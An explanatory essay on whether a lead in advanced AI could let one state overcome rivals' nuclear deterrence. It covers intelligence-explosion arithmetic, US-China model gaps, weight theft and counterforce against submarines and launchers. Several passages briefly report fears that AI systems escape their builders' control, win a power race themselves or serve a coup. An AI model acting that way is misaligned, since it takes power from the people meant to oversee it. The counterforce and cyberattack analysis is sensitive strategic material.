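# Could Advanced AI Give One State a Monopoly on Power, and Would Its Rivals Believe It?

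## What would a strategic monopoly be, and who says AI could bring one?

A strategic monopoly is a position in which one state can impose its will on its rivals despite their nuclear deterrents. Some strategists hold that the first state to build sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could reach that position. Others think nuclear weapons rule it out, and still others expect the AI's builders to lose control of it before any state can dominate the others.

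*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. The lower kind, subnuclear dominance, is overwhelming military or economic superiority that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. A state with it might wreck a rival's power grid in one cyberattack or swamp its army with drones, but would still have to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation. The higher kind, a strategic monopoly, would free the state from that constraint. The paper's possible routes to one include sensors that reveal where missile submarines are hiding and a missile defence good enough to stop whatever a rival fires back.

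Such power would come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers instead discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that does about as well as a person, or better, across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Whether one state could dominate depends more on how far its AI is ahead of everyone else's than on which label applies.

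The older term "decisive strategic advantage" covers nearly the same ground. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as superiority, in technology and otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is a single AI project. Bostrom asked whether one project would get to "dictate the future", as Katja Grace (2014) put it in the summary *Superintelligence 7*. Strategists later applied the idea to states. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the advantage is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. The United States and Russia can each already destroy most of the world's large cities, but neither rules the world.

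### What nuclear weapons prevent

The main obstacle to domination is mutual assured destruction. If either of two nuclear powers attacks, the other retaliates in kind, and both lose their cities. Each can deter the other without being able to win a war, as long as it is sure it can retaliate.

That assurance rests on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's attack and be used to retaliate. States build one by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation needs a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The strike has to be close to perfect, since a handful of surviving warheads can destroy several cities.

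No higher authority protects states, so each protects itself, and the steps it takes tend to make others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A missile shield is the standard example. The state building it may want only protection, but a rival sees that this state could soon strike without fearing retaliation, so the rival builds more missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AI makes the problem worse because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. A data centre used to design medicines one month could be used to design weapons the next, and it would look the same from a satellite.

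### Four links in the argument

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case that supporters of dominance make. They argue that once AI systems can do most AI research, each advance would speed up the next, and even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would use its AI for weapons, defences and industry. It could then neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and keep them from regaining power.

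This argument needs four claims to hold: one actor gets a large lead in AI, the lead turns into usable power, that power overcomes nuclear deterrence, and the advantage lasts. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, the whole argument has about a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, as nobody has measured any of the four probabilities. Rejecting one claim does not make AI strategically harmless, and the remaining danger depends on which claim fails.

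The expectation of a large lead rests mostly on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, making progress rapid and self-reinforcing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a dissent that Grace published alongside the summary, thought a decisive jump unlikely because new technologies usually spread and a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need a far smaller rise. Even if no country pulls far ahead, AI could change the ranking of powers. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, described such a "systemic shift" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Senate testimony that drew on a paper with Joel Predd. In Mitre's reading of military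 history, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

A lead in AI also does not yet give a state power over anybody. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million elite programmers at the touch of a button. Such a model might lead to what Mitre and Predd call a "wonder weapon", for example an AI so good at finding holes in enemy networks that its owner could strike first and leave the victim unable to strike back by the same means. That particular weapon would not disable the victim's missiles.

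Political obstacles, as well as engineering ones, can keep a leader in AI from turning its lead into control. Grace noted that copies of a very capable AI may work for many different owners, in which case nobody holds the combined power. Mateusz, in a study for the group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. None of those opponents faced anything like superintelligence, so the cases don't settle much, but they show that a list of capabilities is a poor predictor of control. A leader that failed to gain control would still have excellent AI and probably a good deal of money.

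A strategic monopoly, unlike subnuclear dominance, would require AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that mutual vulnerability is extremely hard to escape even with AGI. If he is right, the leading state might still prevail in every dispute over which its rival would not risk nuclear war, which could be most disputes.

A strategic monopoly could be temporary or permanent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but it had not turned that lead into permanent control by the time the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, explained why a lead in AI might go differently. The leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, and with good enough surveillance it could suppress internal challengers indefinitely. The result would be a "singleton",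 a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a similar disagreement in economists' intuitions. Some expect rivals to invest and imitate until an early lead is gone, while others expect AGI to let the leader entrench itself for good. The claim that AI could bring a monopoly of a few years is weaker than the claim that it could bring a permanent one, but it is still worrying, because a leader who expects to lose the advantage has a reason to use it soon.

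### Who has made the claim

The intelligence explosion is the oldest part of the idea. The British mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off a cycle of improvement that would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom added the strategic question of what happens if one project reaches that point first. By Mateusz's account, a race for world dominance became a prominent theme in American debate about AI only in 2024. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority".

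In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, turned this into a proposal. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) first recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, named after the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners asked Congress for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority class for defence orders. They defined AGI as systems that would match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence.

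The commissioners named "U.S. AGI leadership" as the goal in their recommendation, which did not mention monopoly or domination. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless treat the proposal as a project with the stated aim of gaining a strategic monopoly, and predict that China would not sit idle while it went ahead. If three authors based in the United States could read the proposal that way, officials in Beijing could too.

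Views on what to do about the prospect fall into several camps:

- Racers such as Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States and its allies to get there first and use the lead to set terms for everyone else.
- Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and want to build a system of deterrence on that threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
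- Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, speak for those who want an internationally coordinated halt, because they expect humans to lose control of superintelligence by default.
- Fearon and other sceptics doubt that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, and Fearon worries more about terrorists with AI-designed weapons and about mass subversion.
- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, through AI infrastructure that can take a blow and defences against AI-enabled weapons.
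- Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to automate a large share of human work without letting any one power prevail over the rest.

The advantage might not belong to a state, though the racers usually assume it would. Grace's summary of Bostrom distinguishes the people who build an AI from the people who control it, and the second group might be a company's management or a faction inside a government. Fearon cites work on AI-enabled coups, in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project seizes power with an AI workforce loyal to one person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a race for monopoly could end in victory for the AIs themselves rather than for any human group.

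### Possible, sought, believed

People who argue about AI supremacy often treat three questions as one: whether a monopoly is possible, whether any state claims or seeks one, and whether its rivals believe it has one or soon will.

Mateusz distinguishes a technology that could exist in principle from one that the United States could build soon enough to justify the investment. Two further questions are whether American supremacy would be good and whether a race would still be worth running once China reacts. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. We also can't infer much about a government's intentions from the possibility of a monopoly. A government can seek one in secret, claim one it lacks, or gain one by accident while pursuing economic growth.

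Belief is a matter of degree, and a decision-maker's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. A president who puts the chance of a rival's monopoly at one in ten does not believe in it in the ordinary sense, but might still order sabotage because the loss would be so great. Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of AGI could become "as critical as the technology itself". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence that perceptions matter. It describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. But the participants were playing roles, and the more hawkish ones may have been readier to believe in the advantage to begin with.

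Since belief and reality can come apart, there are four cases to consider.

If the advantage is real, or soon will be, and rivals believe in it, they can foresee a date after which their survival depends on the leader's goodwill. The leader may promise to behave, but it cannot credibly promise not to use power that it will hold later, which is known as a commitment problem. Rivals may then see a preventive attack, made now to stop the leader from becoming stronger later, as the less bad choice. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states know that it does, and that these same two assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

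If the advantage is real but rivals do not believe in it, they may treat a genuine threat as a bluff or refuse terms they would have accepted had they known. They may also miss their chance to disperse their missiles or bargain from strength. The leader may decide that only a demonstration will convince them, but it is hard to demonstrate the ability to disarm a nuclear power without starting a war.

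An advantage that does not exist can do much of the same harm as a real one if rivals believe in it. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, writes of preventive attacks on a rival's "real or imagined" progress, and data centres would be bombed in either case. Frightened rivals might also drop safety checks to catch up, or make concessions to a state that could not have enforced its demands. Mateusz assumes that neither side can win the race and considers how it would end. In one outcome, the two powers reach a standoff like the Cold War's, with more destructive arsenals than they started with.

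The situation is calmest when the leading state's advantage isn't real and its rivals rightly dismiss it, but the leader may still believe in it. It could then issue an ultimatum, have its rivals refuse, and find no easy way to back down. Mateusz also points out that an AI unable to give any one state a monopoly might still be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation.

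## Could one country's lead in AI grow large enough?

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by a few months, and at today's pace of progress that lead is too short to give the United States power over China. Those who expect a monopoly think an intelligence explosion will widen the lead, because the country with the best AI could also improve its AI fastest. How much the lead would grow depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

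### When progress feeds on itself

Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. But if the researchers are AI systems, each discovery can also make them better at research. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times the software's ability doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the amount of research that the software can do in a month on a fixed stock of chips, and E all the research effort so far. In suitable units,

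A = E^r and dE/dt = A.

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r = 2, the second takes about four months and the third takes three. With r = 1, every doubling takes six months. With r = 0.5, the second takes a year and the third takes two years.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI research, and r probably falls as the software approaches the best that a given chip can run. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call it a key uncertainty whether jumps in capability would soon start to shrink.

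Research also needs computing power, because a lab has to test its ideas by running them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Under this formula, ten times as much labour on the same chips gives only about 3.5 times the progress, and a lab would need about 66 times the labour to go ten times faster. If AI takes over the labour while the stock of chips stays fixed, acceleration requires r to exceed about 1.8 (1 divided by 0.55) rather than 1. The exponents are a modelling choice, and the real limit could be harsher, since at some point extra researchers would have no spare chips to run experiments on.

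AI can loosen the limit by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this skill experimental taste and measures it in computing time. A researcher who reaches the same result in half the computing time has twice the taste, which is as useful as a machine that runs twice as fast. If AI's taste improved in step with its labour, the threshold for r would drop back to 1.

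A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for one round of results before it can design the next. It can also run short of data. An AI can write its own mathematics problems and check the answers, but data on how a drug or an aircraft behaves must come from the physical world.

### What a speed-up does to a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival when its research suddenly becomes ten times faster, while the rival's continues at the old pace. In the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The rival reaches the point where the leader stood at the start, so the gap grows from six months to five years, measured at the old pace.

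In general the gap becomes L + (s − 1)d, where L is the original lead, s is the speed-up and d is how long the rival goes without it. Starting from a six-month lead, the formula gives these gaps:

| Speed-up | Rival speeds up at once | Rival speeds up after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 9 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 5 times | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
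| 10 times | 6 months | 2.75 years | 5 years | 9.5 years |

The rival's delay matters about as much as the size of the speed-up. If the rival matches a tenfold speed-up in three months, the gap is only slightly larger than if it matches a fivefold speed-up in six.

In calendar time, the rival is still six months behind, because once it also runs ten times faster, it can cover those five years of progress in six months. If both sides sped up on the same day, the rival would reach the leader's present level in about 18 days. A leader could therefore have far better AI than its rival but only a short time to use it. The example assumes a single jump in speed. If r is above 1, the leader keeps accelerating, and each month of delay sets the rival back more than the one before.

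### How fast AI research is going now

The speed-up measured so far is much smaller than tenfold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, using performance data for released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

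Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. On r, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is mild evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen, but one year at one company can't show where returns start to fall.

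Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up in progress comes from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and the extra chips also speed up progress. Counting the chips' effect separately brings AI's share below half. This matters for the size of a national lead because a speed-up that comes from buying chips lasts only while the buying continues.

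The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, read the METR figures as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. At that rate, a rival that starts six months behind and takes six months to match the speed-up ends up about ten months behind. So AI is already adding to the leader's advantage, but not by enough to stop a rival from competing. For a monopoly, the speed-up would have to become several times larger.

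A test by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests that one country's lead in AI might grow large enough to give it a monopoly on power. They set eight AI research problems and had each model decide which experiments to run, while a separate coding agent did the programming with a limit of 40 hours on a single chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best humans, at about a thirtieth of the cost, though the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

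Other results from the same experiment are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, even though the models now reach good answers much sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, which is closer to how real research works, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the scientific literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the lack of new components may be due to the problems and the 40-hour budget as much as to the models.

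AI seems weaker at deciding which problems deserve attention. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, though a proposal that nobody published could still be good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for chance. A country that automated experiments but not the choice of problems would probably get a one-off speed-up, after which its pace would depend on its human scientists.

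### Forecasts for full automation

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts changed substantially within three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. At that time, their most aggressive model implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from the METR report three months later. They name that report as the biggest reason for the change, so their forecast does not independently confirm it. If METR's estimate is too high, the forecast probably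 is too.

The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that progress will be much slower, with full automation more than a decade away. If he is right, rivals have plenty of time to copy the leader, buy chips and train people before the leader fully automates its research, compared with perhaps a year if the AI Futures Project is right.

### The distance between the United States and China

The most recent comparisons put the lag at three or four months. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3 had cut the best open models' lag behind the best closed ones from more than a year to about four months. Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a level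 associated with a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Scores give a less steady picture. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro, on its release in October, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm expected the gap between the best open and closed models to shrink from 12 points to 3. By early December, EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's index. Either American companies had pulled away again within weeks or the two reports used different versions of the index, so a single reading of the gap doesn't reliably predict the next.

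All these figures compare models that the public can use. A company may keep a stronger model for its own research, and that hidden model would drive any intelligence explosion. The real gap could be larger than the published one, or smaller if Chinese companies are holding back more.

China also has less computing power. She Zongming says Chinese developers are at a disadvantage in both chips and money. If one country had ten times the other's research computing power and the same amount of labour, it would progress about 2.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Once AI does the labour, however, the labour also runs on chips, and the same tenfold advantage could make research up to ten times as fast. A chip shortage that China can manage today could therefore put it much further behind once AI does most of the research.

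### How a rival catches up

Stealing the leader's model weights is the fastest way to close a gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, whose top level can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They doubt that a company could reach level four or five through a quick effort of a few months. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety practices, judged that none of them was on course to protect its weights from states by 2027. The AI Futures forecasters think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that can replace human researchers, and perhaps the weights too.

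In the worked example, a rival that steals the leader's model after three months catches up that day. The gap after that depends on chips and skill. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many AI researchers, so the leader starts to pull ahead again. If the leader's research is running ten times faster than before, a month-old stolen model is behind by what used to be ten months of progress. The rival would therefore want to keep stealing models, which may be hard. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that companies would tighten security after a theft and leave attackers with only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A stolen training recipe stays useful for longer than a stolen model because the rival can use it to build its own next model.

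A rival can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on it, and according to She Zongming, three US security agencies have acted against the practice. Moonshot denies that K3 was a copy and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. It released K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on distillation alone, but it could have collected the answers earlier. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a leader that kept its best AI for internal use would cut off this source.

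Published ideas and open-weight models help everyone who is behind. Anyone with enough hardware, including an American company that has fallen behind, can build on an open Chinese model. But companies share less when they think an idea gives them an edge. Anthropic described its redactions to the METR report as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions a Chinese engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Most moves between employers are legal, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the continuing flow of staff between laboratories and countries as one sign that no full race is under way. A government that took the race seriously could restrict travel and hiring, but it would lose some foreign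 talent, and its own laboratories would learn less from one another.

### How far ahead is far enough?

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could be decisive, because during an intelligence explosion a few months could separate AI that is about as good as a human from AI that is far better. The argument holds if the speed-up is large and the rival doesn't get it too. But the series also describes American laboratories as barely able to keep out amateur hackers, which makes the second condition hard to meet. Aschenbrenner proposes locking down the laboratories before the explosion starts.

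Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, once argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a country or company might not need an intelligence explosion to gain such an advantage. He accepted Christiano's picture of AI as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At any time since the Industrial Revolution began, he reasoned, a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months should be.

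A single project could build a large enough lead by using everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would then always have more ideas to work with than any competitor, even if it invented less than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo estimated a more than 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the original argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If shared discoveries speed up both sides, the leader's advantage in time shrinks, as when six months became 18 days in the example above. If each side speeds up only through its own discoveries, the lead in time stays the same and the lead in ideas grows. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading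 project. Kokotajlo guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

That guess has no data behind it, but the argument applies better to countries than to companies. A government that pooled its leading laboratories and stopped them publishing could concentrate a much larger share of world progress in one project than any company has today. Christiano, who was sceptical about small projects, agreed that a major power could gain a technological lead and eventually win a war easily.

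Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that people who imagine a decisive level of AI tend to picture it facing today's weak AI, when a real rival would have strong AI too. In their example, AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance then depends on the gap between the two, and each of the ways of catching up described above makes that gap harder to maintain.

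This is a good objection to the idea that whoever crosses a finish line first wins everything, but it doesn't rule out a large gap. Moonshot took 93 days to match that one American model. If China took as long to match a tenfold American speed-up, a 93-day lead would grow to about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Matching the speed-up would probably take longer if the Americans kept the model secret and China lacked the chips to run its own AI researchers in large numbers. It would take less time if Chinese spies were already inside the laboratory. Whether two and a half years would be enough depends on what the extra capability can do to a rival's nuclear forces.

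Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion might put one country's AI far ahead of every rival's without giving that country a decisive advantage. The country would have that advantage only if it stayed in control of its AI, and they expect control to become harder when each generation of AI builds the next one quickly and with less caution.

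## Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

No state today could attack the United States, Russia or China and be confident of escaping nuclear retaliation. A country with a large lead in AI might try to change that by destroying its rival's weapons before they could launch, blocking the order to launch them, or shooting down any weapons launched in response. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe these methods but doubt that AI will make any of them reliable enough. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that a big enough lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

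### How complete would the strike have to be?

Suppose the rival has 100 missile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, it rises to about 90 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.99 per cent for each.

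Disarming a rival is much easier for an attacker willing to accept some damage. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that no more than two survive is about 92 per cent. But two launchers can destroy more than two cities if their missiles carry several warheads each, and one missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Missile defence also helps the attacker. If each launcher carries one warhead and the attacker's defences stop nine out of ten warheads, a strike that is 99 per cent effective protects the attacker as well as a 99.9 per cent effective strike would without defences. But if a submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads, the defences would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all.

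In a real attack, a single failure could save many launchers at once. The tracking software might have a fault, a new type of decoy might fool every sensor, or a leak might prompt the rival to move its forces the night before. If the chance of such a failure is 10 per cent, the attacker's chance of complete success can't exceed 90 per cent, however good its weapons are. If the attacker otherwise has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of complete success is about 81 per cent. Sending two weapons at each target doesn't help if both go to the wrong place. When the plan fails like this, most of the rival's arsenal may survive.

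The attacker also has to know its chances of success. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. It can practise finding the rival's submarines in peacetime and fire at targets of its own, but it can't rehearse the whole attack against a country that is trying to survive it. Lalwani imagines a president being told that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To act on that, the president would have to risk American cities on an untried system.

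### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a large arsenal to destroy. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern ones are quieter than the sea around them. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors and pick out signals too faint for a human analyst to notice, but someone would still have to build the sensors. Pimpale suggests a large fleet of radar satellites to spot the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

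The drones may be the weak point. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) notes that they are small, have little power and struggle to communicate underwater. Even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors to watch that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

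A state can gain the ability to find a rival's submarines, keep it for years and then lose it. In the 1980s the United States could probably locate most of the Soviet missile submarines, using underwater microphones, intercepted messages and submarines that trailed them from port. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges that the United States has since lost this ability, partly because submarines have become quieter.

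Specialists mostly expect submarines to stay ahead of efforts to detect them. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects both hiding and detection to improve over the next 20 years, but hiding to improve more. CSIS, a Washington research centre, sees more potential in detection methods that don't rely on sound.

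Pimpale replies that these trends assume both sides have similar technology, whereas AI might put one side many years ahead. That is a fair objection to a forecast measured in decades. But it doesn't remove the physical limits, since a submarine can still dive deeper or slow down to leave less of a wake.

A state can also make its submarines harder to find by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests using swarms of underwater drones that imitate missile submarines and change their signatures as they move. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships and submarines couldn't follow. Fearon credits that idea to Andrew Lim.

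### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI is well suited to searching for them because the work involves recognising patterns in a great deal of data. Winter-Levy believes the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. An AI trained on pictures of launchers, some from public parades in Beijing, could shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. The radar satellites used to look for submarine wakes could also monitor roads at night and through cloud.

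After locating a truck, an attacker still has to pass the location to a weapon and get the weapon there before the truck moves, as Horowitz points out. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could go 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the weapon took ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple either area. An attacker could avoid the problem by tracking every truck continuously and steering its weapons in flight, but then more equipment would have to work perfectly.

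Decoys are cheap and multiply the number of apparent targets. If the owner of 100 launchers built 900 convincing copies, the attacker would have to hit all 1,000 or trust its AI to pick out the real ones. Drivers can move the launchers in short bursts, at night or under cloud. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites tracking them, although this would be highly provocative.

These countermeasures do little to protect launchers parked in their garrisons, where Russia and China keep them in peacetime. Parked launchers are fixed targets, like missile silos and most bombers, so how well they would survive an attack depends on whether their owner has any warning.

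### Blocking the order to retaliate

A country with surviving weapons might still fail to retaliate if its leaders failed to detect the attack, decide on a response or send the order in time. This matters most for missiles in silos, because the attacker knows where they are and the defender has to launch them quickly or risk losing them. Many nuclear states plan for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands.

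Lalwani and Winter-Levy regard cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to paralyse a nuclear response. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from almost anything, but the networks that connect it to the weapons may not be. AI can already find serious software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. But Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to take over a warning system outright, and expects AI to be more useful for slowing the system down or making its operators doubt what they see.

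The attacker would need a way into networks with few outside connections. It would also need conventional or nuclear weapons to destroy the rival's forces before engineers repaired the networks. Killing the rival's leaders could gain the attacker more time, about ten minutes by Pimpale's guess, but it would also remove the people who could surrender.

The defender's best protection is to rely less on computers. It can air-gap its command systems, physically separating them from other networks. Fearon expects that combining strong encryption with random code tables printed on paper could make radio links very secure. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are a simple technology. The first ones contained no computers, and today's aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

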